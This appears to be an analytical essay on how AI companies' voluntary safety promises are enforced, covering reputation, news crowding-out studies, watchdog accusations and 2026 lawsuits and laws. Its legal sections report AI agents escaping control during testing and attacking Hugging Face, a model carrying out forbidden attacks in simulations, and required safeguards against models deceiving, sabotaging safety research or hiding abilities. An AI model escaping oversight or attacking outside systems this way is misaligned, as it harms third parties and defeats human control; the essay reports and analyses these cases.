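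A single departure costs a large company very little. The greater danger is that the company will have to pay all its employees more once it can no longer offer them a mission they believe in. If a company with 5,000 employees had to pay each of them an extra $50,000 a year, it would spend an extra $250 million a year. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent increase of that size has a present value of $5 billion.

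Anthropic is particularly exposed to reputational penalties because much of its early support came from people worried about AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. But disappointed researchers, like disappointed customers, have difficulty finding a better alternative because Anthropic's main competitors are in the same race. Researchers who leave the industry lose their influence over how companies build AI.

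### Officials

Officials are supposed to protect third parties, so they are the natural audience for promises that customers have no reason to enforce. They can also get information that others can't. For example, the signatories of the 2024 election accord gave fuller answers to Senator Warner than to the Brennan Center.

However, officials don't all want the same thing. A government is also a customer, and its armed forces may want fewer restrictions on how they use AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models and were seeking military work. Dropping a restriction could win these companies a government customer. Anthropic was also in conflict with the US Department of War in early 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter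 #69* covered that dispute alongside the dropped pause commitment.

Companies also try to influence the officials who might punish them. Anthropic, for example, drafted a bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but thought it might be no better than passing no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. A company that helps write the rules can use officials' concern about safety to its own advantage, even if it sincerely wants regulation.

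### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public.

It makes three main charges, and the evidence for them varies.

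The first is hypocrisy, because Anthropic warns that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control but is racing to build them. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's announcement also said Anthropic presents this technology to investors as a core advantage. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had also noted that the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. The tension is real, but Anthropic has long argued that it is better to have a careful company among the leaders than to leave the field to careless ones. A reader who accepts that argument won't see the race itself as hypocritical.

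The second charge is that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken them, most obviously in February 2026. It published that revision with its reasons, so "quietly" is unfair there, but the word reasonably describes how Anthropic dropped its promise to define the fourth AI Safety Level.

The third is that Anthropic lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. The leaked bill gives this some support, since replacing many state laws with one federal law would help an AI company. But it would also help Anthropic's competitors, and the bill was stricter than the rival proposal in some respects.

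None of the three charges is that Anthropic broke a commitment while it was in force, so the statement is better evidence of what a company can lose by revising its promises than by breaking them.

Anthropic had answered some of this criticism before the statement appeared. It defended the February revision at the time, and in October Amodei replied to a critic of the leaked bill. The company also said as it went public that it would put humanity first.

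The signers are too varied for Anthropic to easily dismiss them as a single hostile faction. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Campaigners for a pause in AI development signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks report more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

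A long list of eminent signers is not much evidence about Anthropic's safety practices. A mathematician has no special knowledge of how the company tests its models. Some signers lead other AI companies, which could gain if Anthropic lost business. Others run groups that monitor Anthropic, including Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They know the subject well, but signing a campaign statement makes it easier for Anthropic to call their future assessments biased.

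The signers' disagreements also limit what they can demand. They could not easily call for a pause, for example, because some would welcome it but others would be appalled. PauseAI asked Google for specific changes, such as a timetable for its safety reports. In this statement, the signers ask readers to "reject" Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but they don't request a specific change from the company.

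The statement's timing was good for publicity but less suited to influencing investors. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) covered the statement and also showed protest messages outside Anthropic's headquarters. However, 凤凰网 reports that the statement appeared on the day Anthropic set its final price, after investors had placed their orders. The successful share sale is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the statement was. Had the organisers published it a week or two earlier, investors could have taken it into account and the company might have had to answer their questions.

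### Are companies that promise more punished more?

The statement's signers single out Anthropic because they hold it to the higher standard it claimed to meet. The introduction says Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

Bayes' rule helps to explain when this will happen. Suppose people believe that a careful company would drop an important safety promise 10% of the time, and a careless one 50% of the time. How much trust a company loses when it drops one depends on how much it had before:

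| Chance that the company is careful, before | After | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 15 |
| 70% | 32% | 38 |
| 99% | 95% | 4 |

The reputational penalty is greatest for a company with a good reputation that people still have some doubts about, which fairly describes Anthropic. A company that few people trusted has little reputation to lose, which fits the muted reaction to xAI's breach. A company that almost everyone trusts is also fairly safe, because people assume it had a good reason.

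A company may still benefit from promising a lot. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it recruit staff and win allies for years before critics turned on it. If a reputation is worth $10 billion to a company and later criticism costs it $3 billion, the company is $7 billion better off than if it had promised nothing. Some of what looks like a penalty for making promises is only the loss of a benefit the company no longer deserves.

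Anthropic's case can't show whether its promises increased the criticism it received, because the company differs from its rivals in other ways. It had just made the largest share offering ever, which would have attracted critics whatever it had promised. A better test would compare companies that made different promises but then behaved the same way, for example by releasing equally capable models without a system card.

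Watchdogs can make it less attractive to promise little by grading every company on the same indicators, as the Future of Life Institute does.

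## Why does a crowded news environment weaken accountability?

A watchdog can prove that a company broke a commitment and still change nothing if the people who might punish the company are paying attention to other news. In 2026, an accusation against an AI company often competed with a lawsuit, a security incident and a new model in the same week. Crowded news can make the keep-or-break condition, a(q_b − q_k)L ≥ G, harder to meet in three ways.

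Bigger news can crowd out an accusation. Reporters and readers have limited time, so the chance that the audience notices and acts (a) falls. In the earlier example, even a drop from 10% to 9% would make breaking the promise more profitable than keeping it.

People may also skip an accusation after reading many similar ones, which lowers a again. L can fall too, because even customers who notice the accusation have little reason to leave if every rival faces the same charge.

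Accountability can also weaken when people argue about what an accusation means until the audience gives up. A company that broke its promise and one that kept it will both reply that their critics misread the text. An audience that can't judge these replies will treat the two companies alike, which has the same effect as closing the gap between q_b and q_k. For example, xAI's claim that its limit on lying did not cover a coding model was weak, but a reader had to read its framework to find that out.

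The evidence is much better for crowding out than for the other two.

### Disasters that compete with the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American television networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, whose victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the American ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief.

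Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether such cases were typical, using 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. To measure competing news independently of a disaster's severity, they used the dates of the Olympic Games and the number of minutes the evening news gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

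When those stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a difference of two standard deviations, the chance that the networks covered a disaster fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief fell by 3. These are large effects, because the networks covered only about 10% of disasters and the government helped with about 20%. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6.

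News coverage affected relief most for borderline disasters, those that made the news only when little else was happening. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a news story raised the chance of relief for these disasters by almost 70 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. The average effect over all disasters was probably no more than 16 points.

Most broken AI promises would be borderline news stories at best, and they lack the drama that attracts cameras. A drought had to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one, and a missing safety report is even harder to film than a drought. Delayed attention does less harm here than in a disaster, though, because storm victims need help within days, while an official who missed an accusation in March can still act on it in June.

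### Choosing a busy day

If crowded news reduces the backlash against an unpopular act, anyone who can choose when to act has a reason to choose a busy news day. *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) looks for this behaviour in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It compares the dates of attacks between 2001 and 2011 with those of predictable American events, such as elections, presidential inaugurations and major sports events.

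*Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017) reports that Israel carried out attacks on 53.2% of the days before such events, compared with 38.7% of other days. The pattern held only for operations with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and so to attract criticism. Targeted killings, which the army considered too urgent to postpone, did not follow it, and Palestinian attacks showed no sign of similar timing.

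An AI company can also choose the timing of some of its decisions. It can usually delay publishing a weaker policy by a week with almost no harm to itself, but it can't choose when a journalist will discover a security incident. The study is evidence that the temptation is real, though it can't show how often companies give in to it. It also shows that a single coincidence proves little. Since Israel carried out attacks on 38.7% of ordinary days, nearly three-quarters of the attack days before major American events would probably have seen an attack anyway. Durante and Zhuravskaya could detect the pattern only because they had 11 years of daily records.

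Companies choose the dates of many of their announcements. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, studied 143,583 earnings announcements by American companies from 1995 to 2006. They expected the coming weekend to distract investors on Fridays. Share prices initially responded 15% less to Friday announcements than to others, and the delayed response over the following weeks was 70% larger. Trading volume around the announcement was 8% lower.

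In their model, distraction delays the market's response but does not ultimately reduce it. Announcing bad news on a Friday therefore helps a manager who cares about next week's share price, but not one who cares about next year's.

Other economists dispute the finding. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, found that companies that announce news on Fridays also get a muted response on the other weekdays, which would mean the difference comes from the companies rather than the day. After correcting for this, they found no evidence that investors pay less attention on Fridays. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, describe the American evidence a little differently, saying that the correction removes the Friday effect for most announcements but not for earnings. In a second paper,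 *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), Michaely and colleagues found that the worst earnings news came out on Friday evenings, and that only those announcements looked opportunistic.

Even if DellaVigna and Pollet are right, their most reassuring result may not carry over to AI pledges. Investors can make money by trading on earnings news that others neglected, so they have a reason to go back and look for it. Few people would profit from discovering that an AI company broke a promise months ago, so a breach that everyone missed at the time may never be found.

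Drug safety alerts resemble AI safety news more closely than earnings announcements do. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) found that alerts issued on Fridays were shared 34% less on social media, appeared in 23% to 66% fewer news articles, and were 12% to 51% less likely to get any news coverage. These effects are large, although Friday alerts may differ from other alerts in ways that explain part of the gap, as Friday earnings announcements do.

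### When nobody writes the story

When a local newspaper closes, there may be no story for other news to crowd out. Both a and q_b can fall, because fewer people hear about misconduct and fewer people look for it.

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines how companies behave after a local newspaper closes. It uses federal records of 26,450 violations, from unsafe workplaces to pollution and fraud, at 10,647 facilities owned by 1,383 listed companies. It compares facilities in places that lost a newspaper between 2003 and 2015 with facilities elsewhere, including others owned by the same company. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, which suggests that offences increased more in severity than in frequency.

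Heese and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that local economic decline caused both the newspaper closures and the rise in misconduct. First, the effect appeared mainly in counties with only one newspaper and at companies prominent enough for reporters to follow, which a general decline would not explain. Second, they found a similar result for closures caused by the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took revenue from newspapers but had no direct connection with factory safety. Their data include only the violations that authorities detected, so the true increase may have been larger.

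These companies were breaking laws, so the newspapers supported official enforcement, which voluntary AI pledges lack. Many reporters also cover AI, but few people compare a new system card with an old safety framework, and most of those who do work for a few small watchdogs. Losing one of those watchdogs might resemble losing the only newspaper in a county.

Journalists interviewed for *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* said that national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies could partly replace the monitoring that local papers used to do.

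### How much AI news was there in 2026?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public count of AI incidents called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It listed about 17,991 entries at the end of September 2026 and about 19,672 in early December, an increase of about 25 a day.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each entry is an event that software identifies by grouping news articles about it. Language models then classify the event as an incident if AI contributed to actual harm, or as a hazard if it plausibly could. Some of the autumn increase may be older events, because the OECD is reclassifying entries from before November 2024. The methodology page also gives the usual daily number as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

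The AI Incident Database, which relies on people to find and research its cases, grows much more slowly. It added 109 records from February through April, some of them about earlier events (AI Incident Database, 2026).

| What is counted | Approximate number per day |
|---|---|
| All news events about AI that the OECD's software examines | 1,000 |
| OECD incidents and hazards, late September to early December 2026 | 25 |
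| New records in the AI Incident Database, February to April 2026 | 1 |

These figures measure how much other news an accusation competes with for attention, not how many promises have been broken. The OECD's entries for 29 September include a fake picture of a crocodile that set off a search at a Singapore reservoir, a forecast that 11 million Americans would have to change occupation, Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risk, and a British government test in which an OpenAI model carried out forbidden attacks in 29.2% of simulations. A company that failed to publish a promised safety report would probably not appear, because a missing document is not a harm.

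Most of the AI news that competes with incident reports has nothing to do with harm. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. Attention also moves between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some gained coverage relative to the rest, some lost it, and others came and went.

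### Two coincidences

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute could have reduced coverage of the revision by giving reporters a bigger story about the company, or increased it, since reporters were already writing about Anthropic and might notice a change in its policy. It did not keep the revision out of the headlines.

No similar revision came out in a quiet week, so there is no way to measure how much coverage this one lost to other news. Anthropic's earlier revisions were much smaller and would have received less coverage anyway.

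The timing is not evidence that Anthropic hoped to avoid attention. Durante and Zhuravskaya found strategic timing only around predictable events, and a government dispute is harder to plan around than an inauguration. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a different week, since a company publicly defending its principles does not want headlines about a promise it has abandoned.

The other coincidence came in the autumn, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed its investigation of AI companies the day after the signing of the White House Accord. *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026), a short report on the investigation, mentioned the accord. The accord made the investigation more newsworthy rather than hiding it, because readers could see that a regulator was investigating an industry that had just promised to police itself. The dates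 do not show that anyone meant one announcement to overshadow the other.

On the day the accord was signed, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report had to compete for coverage with the accord, new products at OpenAI's developer conference, the White House's launch of an AI-powered website, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which investors were reading. In his account of the day for Axios, Basu gave the accord the headline and the opening paragraphs. He gave the ignored warnings one sentence in the second half, though he called the report "explosive". One article is a very small sample, but it is a fair example of crowding out, in which editors usually shorten a story rather than suppress it.

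### When heavy coverage helps

More news about AI does not always reduce attention to each story. Eisensee and Strömberg also tested for "disaster fatigue", the idea that people lose interest when similar disasters follow one another, and found the opposite. The networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

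Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. Reporters could then cover each new case as part of an established subject. According to OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, incidents of this kind have intensified discussion of AI risk.

By the end of September there may have been too many cases for this to continue. Parekh (2026) wrote in the technology newsletter *AI* that stories that had been one-offs a few months earlier now felt like "a flood". When companies are reviewing tens of thousands of episodes, no newspaper can report on each one. A few similar stories probably draw attention to one another, but thousands are reported only as a statistic. Interest in incidents also differs from interest in promises, because a reader can follow every report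 of an escaped AI agent without learning whether the company had promised to prevent it.

The general public may not matter much. The condition depends on the attention of people who can hurt the company, and some can hurt it far more than others. Suppose researchers and officials account for half of L, and 40% of them follow safety news closely. Then a is 0.2 even if nobody else notices an accusation, which is twice its value in the earlier example. These specialists still read watchdogs' newsletters when an event like the Olympics dominates the news.

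In the disaster study, the decisions of American diplomats and relief officials depended on what was on television, even though they were specialists whose job included responding to disasters. An official who knows that a company broke its word may likewise do nothing until voters or journalists start asking about it.

### What could be done about it?

Fixed reporting dates would stop a company from picking a busy news day, although an unexpected event could still overshadow the report. In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, a company that commits to a schedule in advance never chooses a day when investors are distracted. In practice, only 5.7% of the announcements they studied came on a Friday, when they expected investors to be more distracted. Anthropic's promise of a Risk Report every three to six months leaves it a three-month window to choose from.

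AI developers should not all report on the same date. IR Magazine's *Friday* (2014) summarised research which found that when many companies announced earnings on the same day, the announcements received fewer news stories and fewer people downloaded the official filings. Giving each developer its own week would avoid this.

Companies should disclose a serious breach or a major revision immediately, because scheduled reports are too slow. Australia requires listed companies to disclose important news as it arises. Chapple and colleagues found no sign that investors there neglect Friday announcements, and they credit the disclosure rules. That is plausible, but if the Friday effect reported in the United States is mostly an illusion, there was little neglect for the rules to prevent.

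A public change log helps people who were busy when the news came out. For each change, the company would give the date, the old and new wording, its reason, and one sentence on what the change newly allows it to do. That sentence matters most, because few readers can work out the consequences of an edited paragraph. Watchdogs would still need to save copies, because a company can leave an embarrassing change out of its own log. Anthropic's main version history, for example, omitted the change to its promise to define its fourth safety level.

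A news story about a breach disappears after a day or two, but a standing tracker keeps the breach visible until the company corrects it. Customers can still see it when they sign a contract, and researchers can see it when they consider a job offer. Trackers are easier to compile when companies answer the same questions. The Hiroshima AI reporting framework, through which AI developers publish accounts of how they manage risks, already provides some common questions, and OECD's *Inside AI risk management* begins a series of analyses of the latest submissions. These submissions are self-reports, so a tracker built on them would have the same weaknesses. Funding several trackers would also be safer than funding one, because newspaper closures did the most damage where no other paper remained.

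Trackers don't settle arguments about what a promise means. That would require a body that hears both companies and critics and rules on accusations. Suppose a careless watchdog accuses 60% of the companies that broke their promises and 30% of those that kept them, and the body upholds 90% of the correct accusations and 10% of the mistaken ones. An audience that reacts only to upheld accusations would hear accusations against 54% of the guilty companies and 3% of the innocent ones. The gap between the two groups would grow from 30 percentage points to 51 without any improvement in the watchdog's accuracy.

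The figures are invented, and they assume a competent and independent body. A single arbiter that depended on the companies for money would have the same problem as Gujarat's auditors, and its mistakes would do more damage than a watchdog's because people would treat its rulings as final. Few people will still be interested in a ruling that comes eight months after a model's release, so the body should have a deadline of perhaps 30 days and should say when a company has refused to provide evidence.

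Watchdogs can also make their accusations more believable by withdrawing the mistaken ones. A correction competes with other news and usually gets less attention than the original charge. The watchdog should put it at the top of the original page, send it to everyone who received the accusation, and change the company's mark in any tracker. Companies will press for undeserved withdrawals, so each correction should explain what new evidence changed the watchdog's mind. A running total of charges made, upheld and withdrawn would let busy readers quickly judge how seriously to take the next charge.

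## When does a broken promise become a legal violation?

A company that breaks a voluntary AI commitment usually breaks no law, with two exceptions. Consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive people, even about matters they had no duty to disclose. A few recent laws also require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### When a promise counts as deception

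Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. In a policy statement from 1983, the FTC set out what it must show to prove deception:

1. The company said, did or left out something that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers were interpreting it reasonably.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did.

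The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, and most states have similar laws. A company that advertises tests it never ran has probably broken the law, but the FTC has little basis for a case against a company that says nothing about testing its models.

In the best-known case of a broken privacy promise, Facebook told users they could keep their information private, then repeatedly let others see it. The company settled with the FTC in 2012, paying no fine but accepting an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices again. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating that order, and the company paid $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

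Facebook paid nothing the first time because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order, and can then fine the company only for violating that order. An AI company that lied about a safety test might therefore spend years under FTC supervision before it faced a fine. Fines can come sooner under state law, since many states allow them for a first offence.

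Revising a promise can also be unlawful. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses for children, had promised not to rent out its customers' personal details. It later changed its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to people who had signed up under the old one. The FTC brought a case in 2004, although the company paid only $4,608. Gateway's customers had handed over their details under the old terms. A similar case would be harder to make against an AI company that weakens its safety framework, because most of its customers gave up nothing in return for the old version. Its employees and early investors may have, but Section 5 protects consumers.

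Many AI pledges would be hard to prosecute for other reasons. Some, such as the White House signatories' promise about their trust and safety teams, are too vague to be false, and judges tend to treat general boasts as sales talk that reasonable people ignore.

To treat a broken promise as deception, the FTC would have to show that the company never intended to keep it, or that the company went on claiming to keep it after it had stopped. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety research would have been a hard case, because the company could have said it meant the promise when it made it. A statement about the past, such as "we ran this test before release", is much easier to check against the company's records.

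Materiality, the requirement that a claim matter to consumers, is a further obstacle when a promise protects people other than the company's customers. The FTC presumes that an explicit claim meets this requirement, but a company can dispute this, and it might well find that few customers chose its chatbot because of its tests for biological weapons risks.

### What the FTC has asked for

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.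 The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, which would require comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC has not accused either company of anything. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but would say no more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

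The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must immediately report and fix security incidents. Holding both positions gives him unusual leverage over the companies, but it may also make him reluctant to bring a case that would embarrass the administration, which has just asked the public to trust the same companies' voluntary accord.

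### The lawsuits of 2026

State officials and campaigners have gone further than the FTC and filed lawsuits.

| Date in 2026 | Who sued | Whom they sued | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe |
| 14 October | A group of state attorneys general | OpenAI | OpenAI misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety |
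| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | The companies are building technology they cannot control |
| 16 November | California | OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered it |

These are allegations. As far as is known, no court had ruled on any of them by early December.

Florida's case and the one filed in October fit deception law best because the alleged victims used the product themselves. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims in Florida's complaint, from deceptive trade practices to negligence, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which would threaten an executive much more than a fine his company could easily afford. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam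 Altman* adds that the state is asking the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance.

California's case against OpenAI comes closest to punishing a broken safety promise. It concerns a test in July during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

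OpenAI has acknowledged the attack. The dispute is over whether its earlier assurances were misleading and whether it should have anticipated the attack. A company can describe its safeguards honestly and still be wrong about how well they work.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap would be strong evidence of deception if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list. Otherwise, the state would have to argue that the omission was itself misleading.

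Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California was singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general. The state disputes that last claim. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, in passages quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. A court, unlike a watchdog, can settle that dispute by examining what OpenAI handed over.

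Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. The nonprofits' case relies heavily on the companies' own warnings and hardly depends on broken promises. The complaint cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The lawsuit aims to stop the development of advanced AI, as the title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) states.

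Private groups that sue under this California law can seek a court order but not fines, and they must show that they themselves lost money or property. The case may fail on that point before a judge considers whether AI is too dangerous to build. Even so, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage frank statements about risk.

### Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

Deception law mostly punishes companies for what they say, but California's SB 53 also punishes them for failing to do what they said they would. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments they carried out under the framework.

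The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

Under SB 53, the company chooses its own rules and can change them. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. The company therefore violates the law if it breaks its rules, but not if it revises them and publishes the revision.

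In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the idea behind California's law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving officials the power to check their claims. California is still making basic choices about how to apply the law, including how detailed a framework has to be. New York and Illinois were the second and third states to enact such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents.

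The European Union's approach is less direct. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to do this. Signing the code and then ignoring it doesn't in itself break the law, but the company loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act. The European Commission can fine the company if it violates the Act.

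| Law | In force in early December 2026? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Yes | Generally none for a first deception; more than $50,000 for each violation of an order |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
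| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Nobody is known to have paid a fine yet under any of the three AI laws, or under Section 5 for breaking an AI safety commitment. However, on 1 September the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

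SB 53 also has a large gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack triggered none of the law's disclosure rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. The change would cover conduct, like that of OpenAI's own agents in the attack, that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

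This gap may help explain why California relied on older laws in November. The front page of its complaint cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which long predates modern AI.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 on two occasions. The first came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a model at that level needs special safeguards to stop it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without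 them.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. In the safety report released with the model, it said these safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

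OpenAI's reading is hard to accept with confidence because the company itself called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow it or update it in time. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found no ambiguity. She points out that OpenAI wrote in its safety report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

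In a contract dispute, courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. SB 53 does not require them to treat a safety framework the same way. If courts don't, a developer gains by writing unclear rules and explaining them later.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its case depends on the model's lack of autonomy, which the company admits it has no definitive way to measure. It relied instead on tests it considers reasonable substitutes. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. But California would have to prove its case in court, and uncertainty about the measurement would probably help OpenAI.

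OpenAI could also argue that any mistake was honest. That would help if the state accused it of making a false statement about its compliance, because the law has an exception for good faith. The exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework, though a judge might set a lower fine for an honest mistake.

The charge is therefore plausible but unproven. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release, which SB 53 would have allowed. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not say whether it was investigating.

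### The missing risk tiers

The second accusation came in September and concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a different document. OpenAI published it in May 2026 and described it as focused on "specific regulatory obligations". *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company committed in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. The framework's contents page lists the four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

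OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. Their system cards mention no tiers and have no sections corresponding to the four categories.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating. It said the newer framework explains how those practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

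This is a reasonable answer for cybersecurity, where the public got a rating and an explanation, but not the promised tier. It fails for loss of control, which, according to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess. People most wanted to know about that risk, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in the same month it released GPT-5.6.

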